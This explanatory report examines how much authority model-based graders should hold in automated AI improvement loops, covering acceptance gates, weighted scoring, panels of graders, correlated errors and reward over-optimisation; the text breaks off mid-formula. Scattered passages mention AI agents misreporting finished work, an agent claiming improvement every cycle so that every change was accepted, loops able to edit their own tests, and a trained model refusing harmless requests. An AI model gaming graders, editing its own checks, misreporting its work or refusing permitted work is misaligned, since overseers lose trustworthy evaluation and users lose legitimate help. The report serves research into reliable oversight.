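# The authority of model-based graders in automated AI improvement loops

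## Improvement loops, graders and the decision to accept a change

In an automated improvement loop, software repeatedly changes an AI system, tests the changed version and keeps it if the results look better. The system is usually built on a language model, a neural network that produces text, and a change may be as small as one new sentence in the model's instructions. When no exact test can determine which version is better, a second language model often scores them. Researchers call this second model an LLM judge or a model-based grader, or grader for short. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) found that papers on such loops rose from fewer than ten a quarter in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026, though their search favoured recent work.

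Graders make mistakes. When a loop accepts a change because of a mistaken score, the change stays in the system and later changes build on it. Designers therefore have to decide how much authority to give the grader, and two designers can give the same grader very different amounts.

### How a loop runs

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, divide a loop into a solver that does the tasks, a proposer that drafts changes to the solver, and a gate that accepts or rejects each draft. One round runs like this:

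1. The proposer, usually a language model too, takes in the record of earlier rounds and drafts a candidate.
2. The candidate and the incumbent, which is the current version, attempt the same test tasks.
3. One or more scorers mark the results.
4. An acceptance rule turns the marks into a yes or a no.
5. After a yes the candidate becomes the incumbent. After a no the old incumbent stays, and the next round starts from there.

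θ denotes a version of the system, and J(θ) denotes the average score it would earn over every task it might be given. Nobody can observe J, so the acceptance rule uses scores on a sample of tasks. A false commit occurs when the rule accepts a candidate whose J is no higher than the current version's.

The simplest rule, which Gao and colleagues call the greedy gate, accepts any candidate that scores higher than the current version on a fixed set of tasks. With a small sample, a worse candidate can score higher by luck, and repeatedly using the same tasks favours candidates that happen to suit them. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) also point out in *SAGE* that an edit can raise the average score while breaking cases that the system already solved.

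### What may change, and how easily it comes undone

An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into four components: the model, its context (instructions and memory), its tools, and the architecture that routes work among them. An improvement loop can change any of them.

Instructions are the easiest to restore, because they are text. The worked example in OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents* numbers and dates every version of the instructions and includes a function for restoring an earlier one. Engineers can treat the surrounding code the same way, although restoring old code does not undo what the faulty version has already done, such as sending an email. Engineers often call everything around the model the harness, and the definition in OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop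 with Traces, Evals, and Codex* covers instructions, tools, routing, output requirements and validation checks. Because the harness includes those checks, a loop that is allowed to edit all of it can edit its own tests. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, prevents this in a self-improving research agent by keeping the scorers and the gate in a part of the program that the agent cannot write to.

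Changes to an agent's memory, the notes it carries from one session to the next, can be reversed if someone keeps the old notes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a preview of dreaming, a feature that reviews past sessions on a schedule and rewrites an agent's memory, either automatically or after a person has looked at the changes. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new Dreaming feature*, it builds a new memory from the old one and up to 100 past sessions and leaves the original intact.

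Changes to model weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, are the hardest to undo selectively, because nobody can read a weight update and strike out the one bad lesson in it. But a team that saved the earlier weights can undo the whole update by loading them again. Chen and colleagues see more danger in a corrupted skill, a reusable written procedure, in a library that many agents share, since the fault spreads to every agent that loads it. The number of copies of a change may matter more than the medium that holds it. The same judgement can also be stored in different media. In the benchmark *S3Gym* (2026), a model plays games, judges its own play, and carries the lesson forward as raw history, as a summary in memory or as training data for its weights.

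Being able to reverse a change reduces the harm of wrongly accepting it only if someone notices the mistake, and the scores used to accept the change will seldom reveal it.

### Graders and the other kinds of signal

A grader does one of three jobs. It scores an output against a rubric (a written list of criteria), compares the outputs of two versions and picks the better one, or reviews the text of a proposed change before anything runs. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a grader of the third kind, used on contract and compliance work. It checks whether a proposed edit to the instructions is general, concise, structurally sound and possible to carry out. It does not judge whether the edit works, which the loop measures separately. Wahi uses a model for this review because no mechanical rule can distinguish an instruction that states a general lesson from one fitted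 to a particular test case.

Loops also use deterministic checks (tests fixed in code), measured task outcomes, and human review. This comparison largely follows Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers. The examples use a hypothetical assistant that answers a shop's customers.

| Signal | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | A script looks for the order number in the reply | Fast, cheap, same result every time | Fails good answers in an unexpected form |
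| Measured outcome | The database shows the correct refund | Captures the result itself | Needs an end state that software can observe |
| Model-based grader | A model scores the clarity of an explanation | Copes with open-ended work | Varies between runs; needs calibration against people |
| Human review | A support manager reads the reply | Closest to expert judgement | Slow and expensive |

An agent's reply can misreport the outcome of its work. For example, an agent may say at the end of a session that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation, and a grader that sees only the conversation cannot detect the error.

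Anthropic recommends deterministic checks where possible and model-based graders where necessary. That is a sensible default, but a deterministic check can be consistently wrong. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce research results. One check rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After engineers corrected this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

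Graders exist because much valuable work has no single correct answer to match. Two good market reports may have almost no sentences in common, and experts may disagree about which is more complete. Chen and colleagues cite early work in which graders agreed with people about 80% of the time but also favoured longer answers, answers in a certain position and answers from their own model. They rank formal proof checkers as the best signal, followed by running code, learned graders and a model's confidence in itself, and they observe that loops improve more reliably with higher-ranked signals. They call this a qualitative pattern across the literature and do not claim to have measured it.

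### Accuracy and authority

A grader's authority is how much its verdicts affect whether a change is accepted. This is separate from its accuracy, which is how often those verdicts are right, so a very accurate grader may have no authority and a poor one may make the final decision.

Suppose a proposer drafts 100 changes, of which 20 are real improvements, and the grader correctly judges 90% of the improvements and 90% of the other changes. If the grader alone decides, the loop accepts 18 improvements and 8 false commits, so nearly a third of the accepted changes are bad. If a separate check must also pass, and it stops half of those bad changes and a tenth of the good ones, the loop accepts about 16 improvements and 4 false commits. With the same grader accuracy, the loop loses roughly two improvements and avoids four mistakes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake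 does.

*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) isolates the effect of authority when one model reviews another's decisions. Ali holds the proposal, the task information, the model and the review itself fixed, and varies only the conditions under which the review becomes binding. The reviewer can either override freely or replace a decision only after producing a record, which software can validate, of a broken constraint and a compliant repair. Across two models and two sets of 96 tasks, the stricter arrangement sharply reduced the number of correct decisions that the reviewer made wrong, and kept most of its repairs. Ali concedes that the direction of this result follows partly from the rule. The tasks were also individual decisions, so the effect sizes may not carry over to improvement loops. In a further test, offering the reviewer an explicit choice to retain, replace or escalate changed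 how it behaved. This complicates the separation of authority from judgement, because a grader's powers can affect its verdicts.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the fully general case, no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can guarantee both that it never accepts a non-improvement and that it never misses an available improvement. The proof relies on programs that refer to the gate itself and implies no particular error rate for an ordinary loop. But it does mean that no universal gate, however good its grader, can spare designers the choice between the two kinds of error.

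### Six degrees of authority

A grader may only report its results, or it may rank candidates, contribute a weighted score to the decision, veto a change, approve one alone, or rewrite the grading standard. In the earlier example of the shop's assistant, a proposer rewrites the assistant's instructions every night, and software runs the old and new versions on the same 100 stored cases. A script can check 60 of them, for example by confirming that the right refund went through. The other 40 depend on how good an explanation is, and a grader passes or fails each one. One night's results are as follows.

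| | Script passes (of 60) | Grader passes (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 50 | 28 |
| New instructions | 48 | 34 |

The grader rates the new instructions higher than the old ones. If it may only report, its rating goes into a log for the staff, and the rule counts the script's cases. Since 48 falls short of 50, the old instructions stay. Ganesan's gate for self-edits compares test scores without using a model's judgment, allows a small margin for noise and caps the rise in cost. Ganesan has put only one such edit through it, and that edit failed on cost. Even a grader that only reports has some influence if the proposer reads the log, because the next draft will lean towards whatever the grader rated highly.

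Suppose instead that the proposer drafts five rewrites and the shop can test only one. The grader ranks them, the shop runs the top one, and the script determines whether to accept it. The grader cannot get a weak version accepted, but the other four are never tested, and the real improvement may have been among them. *Rehearse* (2026) uses this arrangement for automated machine-learning research. A judge picks which modification gets a full training run, and the measured result determines whether it stays.

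The grader's cases can be weighted and added to the scripted cases. The new instructions win 82 to 78 if each of the grader's cases counts as much as a scripted case, but lose 56.5 to 57 if it counts a quarter as much. At a weight of one third the old and new instructions tie, because the gain of six on the grader's cases exactly offsets the loss of two on the scripted cases. OpenAI's worked example combines four scorers, one of them a language model, and passes a result if three of the four pass it or if their average reaches 0.85. A result that the model fails can therefore still pass if the other three pass it. A perfect score from the model can also make a result pass when two of the other scorers failed it. For example, if the others give 0.75, 0.8 and 0.9, the average is still above 0.86.

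A grader with a veto can block a change but cannot get one accepted on its own. The new instructions must match the old ones on the script's cases and also receive a favourable verdict from the grader. Tonight they did not match the old ones, so they fail regardless of the verdict. Had they passed 52 scripted cases, enough to match, an unfavourable verdict could still have stopped them.

When the grader alone approves changes, the version it prefers is accepted. The new instructions go live despite the two lost refund cases. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) set up two loops of this kind. In one, the decision was based on the agent's own report, and since the agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, every change was accepted. In the other, a separate and stronger model read the changes and decided whether to accept them without seeing the true measure of success.

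Finally, the grader may rewrite the standard. It might drop the requirement that explanations mention the returns policy, which would make the test easier for both versions from the next night. If scores then rose from 78 to 85 over a month, the cause could be better instructions or a softer rubric, and the scores alone would not show which. Chen and colleagues describe research agents that already revise the rubrics for their own reports, with the aim of making the rubrics stricter.

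These degrees of authority cannot be strictly ordered from weakest to strongest. A grader with a veto can block any change but cannot get one accepted, while a grader whose score carries a small weight can tip a close decision either way. A grader that only ranks ideas can still exclude a good one before anyone has measured it.

### Accepting a change and rewarding a model

A grader can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces outputs, receives scores, and becomes more likely to produce what scored well. In the basic version, each output y to a prompt x moves the weights θ by

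η (r − b) ∇ log π(y | x),

where r is the grader's score, b is a typical score for comparison, π(y | x) is the model's probability of producing that output, and η sets the size of the step. No yes or no stands between the score and the system. Every score above b makes its output a little more likely, and every score below b makes it a little less so.

If the shop's grader slightly overrates replies that open with an apology, the error matters in the nightly loop only when it changes the decision, and it largely cancels if both versions apologise equally often. In training, the same bias pushes the model towards apologies at every step, possibly thousands of times, and no one can veto any of those steps. Chen and colleagues trace one line of this work to Self-Rewarding Language Models, a method in which the model that writes the responses also judges them.

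The two uses can be combined. A team may train a model on a grader's scores and then use other tests to decide whether to release it. A nightly loop that picks the best of thousands of candidates also relies on its grader much more heavily than one that tests a single rewrite. Over-optimisation, in which a rising score stops bringing real improvement, is therefore a risk both in training and in deciding whether to accept a change. However, an experiment on training rewards does not by itself show how large the risk is for nightly decisions.

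### Four positions

Some designers let the grader decide because it can judge open-ended work fast enough to keep up with the loop. Others treat its score as one weighted signal among several, hoping that the errors of different scorers partly cancel out. Wahi proposes that the grader only advise, subject to deterministic checks it cannot override, and runs a system called PROCTOR this way. Still others reserve final approval for people, which requires more human involvement than most published loops have. In nearly all the work surveyed by Chen and colleagues, software generates the signal while people audit the outcomes and control deployment.

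## The case for letting the grader decide

A designer who lets the grader decide puts nothing between its verdict and the new version of the system. The argument for doing so has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Much of what people want from an AI system has no exact test.
2. People cannot review changes as fast as a loop produces them.
3. Graders agree with people often enough for their verdicts to be useful.
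4. Graders improve as language models improve.
5. So where no exact test exists, the strongest available grader should make the decision.

Few people would claim that an exact test exists for whether an explanation is clear or medical advice is sound. AI agents also work faster than people and cost less to run. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the cost of running one of their AI research agents at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. People might still review a selection of the changes, but they could not review them all.

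Agreement is harder to determine because it depends on the test. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared graders on standard sets of answer pairs in which one answer is labelled as better. RewardBench is a general set, and JudgeBench has 620 difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The last column counts a pair only if the grader picks the better answer when shown the two answers in both orders.

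| Grader | RewardBench | JudgeBench | JudgeBench, right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.5% | 63.1% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 89.9% | 67.1% | 53.0% |
| JudgePanel (14B) | 91.3% | 74.5% | 68.0% |

JudgePanel is a small model that Qian and colleagues trained on transcripts of several graders discussing a case. It beat general models five times its size, and tuning it on a few hundred labelled examples raised its JudgeBench accuracy to 77.9%. Graders seem to be improving, but the same grader can be right nine times in ten on one test and fewer than seven times in ten on another. JudgeBench also mostly covers subjects in which answers can be checked, while improvement loops need graders most when checking isn't possible.

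### AI feedback and self-rewarding models

Engineers first gave models this kind of authority in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses and a reward model learns to predict their choices. From 2022, researchers began to replace the human comparisons with a language model's, which reduces the cost of annotation, as *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. In self-rewarding language models, the same model writes the responses and judges them. Such a model may become a better judge as it becomes a better writer, but it may have the same blind spots in both roles.

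In their survey of self-improving systems, Chen and colleagues treat every improvement loop as a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgement. Of 1,250 papers, they count 318 that try to improve the evaluator itself, and 82% of those 318 date from 2026.

### Rubrics as rewards

A grader's overall score is hard to inspect, so researchers have broken it into written criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used two OpenAI models to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question from a reference answer, and to label each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. During training, a grader either marks each criterion separately, with the weighted marks combined into a reward, or reads the whole list and gives one score. Models both write and apply the criteria, but the reference answers come from existing datasets, so some knowledge still comes from outside.

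In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested how much the grader matters when the rubrics stay the same. They trained five copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on these medical and scientific questions, changing only the grader between copies. Each copy wrote eight responses to each question, and its grader's rubric scores served as the reward.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the untrained model scored 0.257 and the copies trained under five different graders scored between 0.296 and 0.339, so training improved the score with every grader. The test was not fully independent, because OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini scored it and was also one of the five training graders. However, on a sample of 1,000 prompts, the copy trained under gpt-4o-mini scored lower than those trained under DeepSeek and Gemini graders, so the gain cannot have come only from learning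 gpt-4o-mini's preferences.

GPQA Diamond is a cleaner check because its science questions have an answer key. The trained copies averaged between 34.5% and 40.6% on it over five training runs each, depending on the grader. If a designer gives one grader sole authority, the results therefore depend heavily on which grader they choose. The grader that agrees most with people on ordinary answers may not be the best one.

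Training with some graders also made answers longer. With gpt-oss-120b as the grader, the share of responses that hit the 4,000-character cap rose from about 4% before training to 97%, and the trained model scored lower than the untrained one on the 1,000-prompt sample. The cap may account for part of that drop. With gpt-4o-mini as the grader, adding a simple penalty on character count cut the average response from 3,869 characters to 1,815 and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314.

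Other rubric experiments lack a check this good. In *Autorubric* (2026), researchers trained a model for 50 steps at a judging cost of only about $12. Validation responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. Average training scores rose for three passes through the data, then declined. A different model graded fresh responses, and its scores moved in the same direction, but the researchers called the result inconclusive because both the responses and the grader had changed.

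### The August 2026 automated-researcher study

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the retitled version of their August study, describes a loop that AI agents ran almost entirely by themselves. The agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train ten faults out of small open models. The faults included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken opinion, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and submitted it to a separate evaluator.

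The agents tried to maximise a combined score on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark b, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect one. It then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. With two benchmarks, closing 40% of one gap and 90% of the other gives 60%, while closing 90% of one and none of the other gives zero. An agent therefore could not win by fixing a single test.

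Model judgement entered at several points:

| Stage | What it tested | What scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before training | Whether the code obeyed the rules and matched its written description | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Score the agents maximised | The fault, on three to five benchmarks | Fixed rules for some benchmarks, a model for others |
| Capability check | 700 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions | Fixed rules |
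| Held-out benchmark | The same fault in a setting the agents never saw | Fixed rules or a model, depending on the benchmark |
| Final audit | Conversations designed to provoke the fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

For all ten faults, the highest-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen ones in the audit and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The gains carried over to the larger models, and the audit showed improvement for almost every fault and conversation length. The audit is the fairest test reported because nobody had used it to select a method. It still relies on one model to judge another's behaviour, although the auditing model wrote new scenarios and was not the one that powered the agents.

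The capability check was lenient. It disqualified a method only if the trained model's confidence interval on at least one test was entirely below the untrained model's, which in practice required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet every reported method passed.

In a further experiment, the score came from the audit itself. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 and tried more than 50 solutions. The best reached an alignment score of 65%, while the released model, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This comes closer to letting the grader decide, but a solution could still be rejected for exceeding separate limits on side effects.

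In the first version of the paper, the researchers wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The revised version refers to benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance, which is more accurate because a fallible model graded some of them. People had also inspected about 25 examples and 25 responses from each benchmark before including it. The study is good evidence that model judgement can steer a search towards real improvements, but weaker evidence for giving a grader sole authority, because no grader in the study had it.

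### From average agreement to sole authority

The fact that graders usually agree with people isn't enough to show that the grader should decide. Researchers measure that agreement on ordinary outputs, and it may not hold for the high-scoring outputs that a loop keeps.

Suppose a grader and people disagree about a share ε of ordinary outputs, and the loop keeps the share s that the grader scores highest. In the worst case the grader's mistakes all lie among the outputs kept, and it is wrong about

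min(1, ε / s)

of them. With 80% agreement, ε is 0.2. If the loop keeps the better half of its drafts, up to 40% of what it keeps could be mistakes. If it keeps the best fifth, the agreement figure no longer rules out that all of it is. Even 98% agreement gives no guarantee to a loop that keeps one draft in fifty.

Real mistakes will rarely form such a harmful pattern. But the loop favours one kind of mistake, because it keeps drafts that the grader overrates and discards those it underrates. Training weakens the guarantee further, because the calculation assumes that the loop chooses among ordinary outputs, and a model in training starts to produce kinds of outputs that the agreement test never included.

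The usual way of choosing a grader cannot measure how it will treat the responses that training later produces. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, reports how often candidate graders matched a reference panel on responses that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an off-the-shelf model, gave to 2,000 medical and scientific prompts. That is a reasonable test for comparing graders before training.

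In one run reported by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, twelve agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model, with audit scores on ten kinds of harm as the target. The top version scored 48.0 on the loop's measure, but the loop rejected it for refusing too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 failed for this reason. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6.

The grader may have read those conversations correctly, since a model that refuses nearly everything does little harm, but the score no longer measured what the researchers wanted. The check on refusals was also a model's judgement, made by asking a different question about the same conversations, which supports the case for graders. In a parallel run on a 72-billion-parameter model, however, the four highest-scoring versions also failed a school mathematics test with fixed answers.

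Chen, Wen and Kirchner also audited methods from different points in the rankings for two faults, scoring them from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. For deception, a method from the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1, one from near the middle 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the scores in the same order were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. Most of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. With only four methods audited per fault, the researchers could not tell whether the benchmarks had stopped providing useful signal, the small models had reached their limit, or improvement was continuing too slowly to detect.

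### Retraining the grader on the new outputs

The natural reply is that people can keep the grader up to date by checking it on any unfamiliar outputs that selection produces and retraining it where it fails. Its measured agreement would then apply to the outputs it judges.

A mathematical argument also supports this. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* shows that shifting a little probability from response j to response i changes the expected score in proportion to E(i) − E(j), the difference between the grader's scores for the two. As a model improves, its responses become similar in quality, and a fixed grader gives them nearly equal scores. Training then has only a weak signal to learn from, or it reinforces differences that do not matter.

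DynamicRubric therefore trains a second model to write new criteria for each batch of responses. The reward for a criterion is v(1 − v), where v is the share of responses that meet it. This is highest, at 0.25, when half the responses meet the criterion, and zero when all or none do. But the reward stays the same if every "yes" becomes a "no", so the model can't learn from it which half is better. DynamicRubric provides that information with a set of answers already ranked by quality, and uses a frozen model to apply the criteria.

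The resulting system went live in WeChat's search service, which handles tens of millions of requests a day. In live tests against the previous production model, it produced statistically significant increases in the number of searches, the time users spent and their positive responses. Users do not share the grader's particular biases, so these results are an outside check. However, the tests measure engagement more than correctness, and the comparison with an older model does not isolate the benefit of updating the grader.

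Designs of this kind differ in which parts they let change. *EvoLM* (2026) keeps the judge frozen and alternates between training the system and training the model that writes the rubrics. *LegalEvolver* (2026) keeps its criteria fixed during each update, then revises them using the updated system's behaviour and drops any that no longer separate good work from bad. In *J-Zero* (2026), the judge adapts. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, a fixed test for graders, rose from 92.6% to 94.0%, with most of the gain on difficult pairs. This is reassuring about the judge's general ability, but a fixed test cannot establish how accurately it grades the newest outputs.

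The clearest support for retraining comes from work on driving. In *VeriFine*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model that explains a road scene and predicts the car's path, using a grader's scores for the explanations as the reward. Human experts and an AI agent revised the grader between rounds, using outputs from the latest model. Each round restarted from the same base model with the same training budget, so the rounds differed only in the grader and the examples it helped to select. The results were also checked without a grader, by measuring path error, the distance between the predicted and actual routes.

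| Grader used in training | Reasoning score | Average path error | Error of the best of six predicted paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.1 | 2.139 m | 1.049 m |
| First round | 77.5 | 2.177 m | 1.106 m |
| Second round | 79.6 | 2.139 m | 1.078 m |
| Third round | 83.1 | 2.117 m | 1.029 m |

With the first grader, the explanations scored much higher but the predicted paths became slightly worse. A loop that relied on that grader alone would have accepted the change. Retraining fixed the problem, and by the third round both measures were better than the base model's. However, the reasoning score had risen by 22%, while the average path was only about two centimetres closer to the real one.

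The repair also relied on judgement from outside the grader. Zhou and colleagues used a second grader, built on human annotations, to monitor progress on a fixed set of scenes. They compared the change in the training grader's score, ΔR, with the change on the fixed set, ΔP, and treated a large gap |ΔR − ΔP| as a sign that the training grader had become unreliable. When the gap was large or progress stalled, cases went back to the experts. Even the experts' corrections were provisional, because they sometimes revised their scores after discussing a case with the agent.

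Retraining therefore answers the objection only where someone can supply better verdicts than the grader's own. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes tasks on which both people and AI agents miss systematic errors. A grader retrained on their verdicts could agree with people more often and still accept the same bad changes.

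## The case for making the grader one weighted signal

Retraining corrects a grader only between rounds. A designer can also bring other evidence into every decision, by treating the grader's score as one term in a weighted sum:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

Each s is the score one signal gives a candidate, and each w is the weight the designer gives that signal. The loop accepts a candidate if its S exceeds the incumbent's or clears a fixed threshold.

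The argument for a weighted sum is that signals with different errors can correct one another. A grader may overrate a faulty program because its comments are polished, but comments don't affect a unit test, so a failed test lowers the total. A test may fail a good answer over its format, and a high grade can offset the lost points. Neither correction is possible if only one signal determines the result. A sum also keeps information that a list of passes and fails omits, such as how much better a candidate scored than the incumbent.

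Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) can use a grader in roughly this way. Language models propose edits to a program, and a function written by the user runs each new version and returns one or more numerical scores. The system stores the results and draws on the better programs when it writes its next prompts. Some qualities, such as simplicity, are hard to express in that function, so a separate language model can grade them. AlphaEvolve then either includes the grade among the program's scores to help steer the search, or discards programs that fail the criterion.

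AlphaEvolve's best-known results, including a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, used exact evaluation. Novikov and colleagues say they have not optimised the system for evaluation by language models, and their ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, do not cover the model-written grades. AlphaEvolve is therefore a working example of the design, but it does not show how much the grade contributes.

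### Weights based on accuracy

A classical result gives the right weights for a simple case. Several voters each say yes or no to a change, each voter has a known accuracy p, and their mistakes are independent. Good and bad changes are equally common, and both kinds of error cost the same. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, showed that the rule most likely to be right gives each voter the weight

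w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. A yes from a voter with accuracy p multiplies the odds that the change is good by p/(1 − p), and a no divides them by the same amount. If the voters are independent, their factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum in which each voter's weight is log(p/(1 − p)). This weight is zero for a voter who is right half the time.

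Suppose a grader has an accuracy of 0.8 and two independent checks have an accuracy of 0.7 each. The grader's weight is 1.39 and each check's is 0.85. If the grader approves a change and both checks reject it, the checks outweigh the grader by 1.69 to 1.39, and their verdict is right 58% of the time. But if the two checks always err together, the second adds no information and the pair counts as one check. The grader then outweighs the pair by 1.39 to 0.85, and its verdict is right 63% of the time.

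Even when the checks are independent, adding them raises accuracy only from 80% for the grader alone to 82.6% for the three-way vote. If the checks are copies of each other and the designer counts both, they outvote the grader whenever they disagree with it, and accuracy falls to 70%. On these numbers, adding the checks makes decisions worse if the checks duplicate each other in more than about a fifth of cases.

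The weights also don't determine where to set the threshold. In the earlier example, only 20 of the 100 drafted changes were real improvements, so the odds that a change is good start at 1 to 4, or −1.39 on the logarithmic scale. Approval from the grader alone raises those odds only to even. If both checks approve a change and the grader rejects it, the change has about a 25% chance of being good, even though the checks have more total weight than the grader. If all three approve, the chance is 84%.

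In practice nobody knows p exactly. JudgePanel, the small trained grader described earlier, would have a weight of 2.35 based on its accuracy on RewardBench and 1.07 based on JudgeBench, so it could count more than twice as much depending on which test the designer used.

### Shared errors and panels of graders

Independence is hard to achieve when the voters are language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of leaderboard data, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong options, independent and evenly spread mistakes would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

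In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as capability increases, and that graders favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. A panel of the strongest available models may therefore be less varied than its designer would expect from the list of suppliers.

A simple formula gives the cost. If n graders are equally noisy and every pair of their errors has correlation ρ, averaging their scores reduces noise by as much as

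n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent graders would. With a correlation of 0.5, ten graders are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two.

Liu and colleagues tested panels as a source of training rewards, using the same small model and rubrics as in their comparison of single graders. They paired graders chosen to differ in supplier, size and training data. The table gives the trained models' scores on HealthBench, the set of medical conversations.

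| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| gpt-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average with large disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and gpt-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and gpt-4o-mini, weighted by confidence with large disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

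The plain average of the two graders did worse than the better grader alone. This is less surprising given the classical result that, with two yes-or-no voters and even starting odds, the best rule is always to follow the more accurate voter. A pair can therefore do better than its better member only by using more information than the two verdicts.

Liu and colleagues weighted each grader's rating by its confidence. Each grader assigns a probability to every rating from 1 to 5, which gives an average rating and a variance. The weight is 1/(1 + variance), so a grader that puts all its probability on 4 has a weight of 1, while one split evenly between 1 and 5 has a variance of 4 and a weight of 0.2. They also removed a response's influence on training when the two ratings differed by more than 1.2 points, which affected about 5% of responses in the medical runs with Gemini and DeepSeek.

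The best combination beat every individual grader, but it was sensitive to its settings. On a sample of 1,000 prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek average scored 0.314 with no filter and 0.330 when the filter dropped 5% of responses. It scored 0.273 when the filter dropped 2%, 0.301 at 9% and 0.251 at 14%, all worse than with no filter. Weighting each grader by the probability of its most likely rating produced a model that scored 0.214, below the untrained model's 0.266.

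Liu and colleagues also chose the medical threshold using prompts from the benchmark on which they reported the result, which may have inflated the 0.364. For the science questions, they chose the threshold on a separate half of the data. The best panel scored 41.2% on those questions and the best single grader 40.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant over five training runs. However, the panel still came first when an unrelated model regraded the medical answers.

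Dropping responses on which the graders disagree can also remove useful evidence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one grader may have correctly spotted a safety problem that the other missed. The filter also misses any error that both graders make, because they agree on that response.

A model should share the most errors with its grader when it grades its own work, but results from self-grading are mixed. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write small software tools and use them. A grader's score was one of several rewards, alongside tests of whether each tool worked. When an 8-billion-parameter model graded its own tools, its accuracy on unfamiliar reasoning tasks was 85.9%, compared with 81.7% under a separate 30-billion-parameter grader. On questions about images, its accuracy was 16.3% with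 self-grading and 28.7% with the separate grader. The tests may have limited the harm from self-grading, as supporters of a weighted sum would expect, but the experiment did not isolate that effect.

### Stated weight and real influence

A signal's influence on the ranking of candidates depends on both its weight and how much its scores differ between them, multiplied together. Suppose tests have a weight of 0.9 and the grader has a weight of 0.1. If the candidates' test scores range from 0.90 to 0.92 and their grades range from 0.3 to 0.9, the tests can move the total by 0.018 and the grader can move it by 0.06, more than three times as much, even though it has a ninth of the weight.

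If all the candidates in a nightly loop tie on the tests, the one with the highest grade wins, whether the grader's weight is 0.1 or 0.001. The effect can be even stronger in training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, samples several drafts for each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each draft's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If every draft has the same test score t, and draft i has grade gᵢ with weight w, its reward is t + wgᵢ. The subtraction removes t and the division cancels w, so a tiny weight affects the model's update as much as a large one.

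Such ties are common on difficult problems. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, give the chance that all G drafts receive the same pass-or-fail result as

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ,

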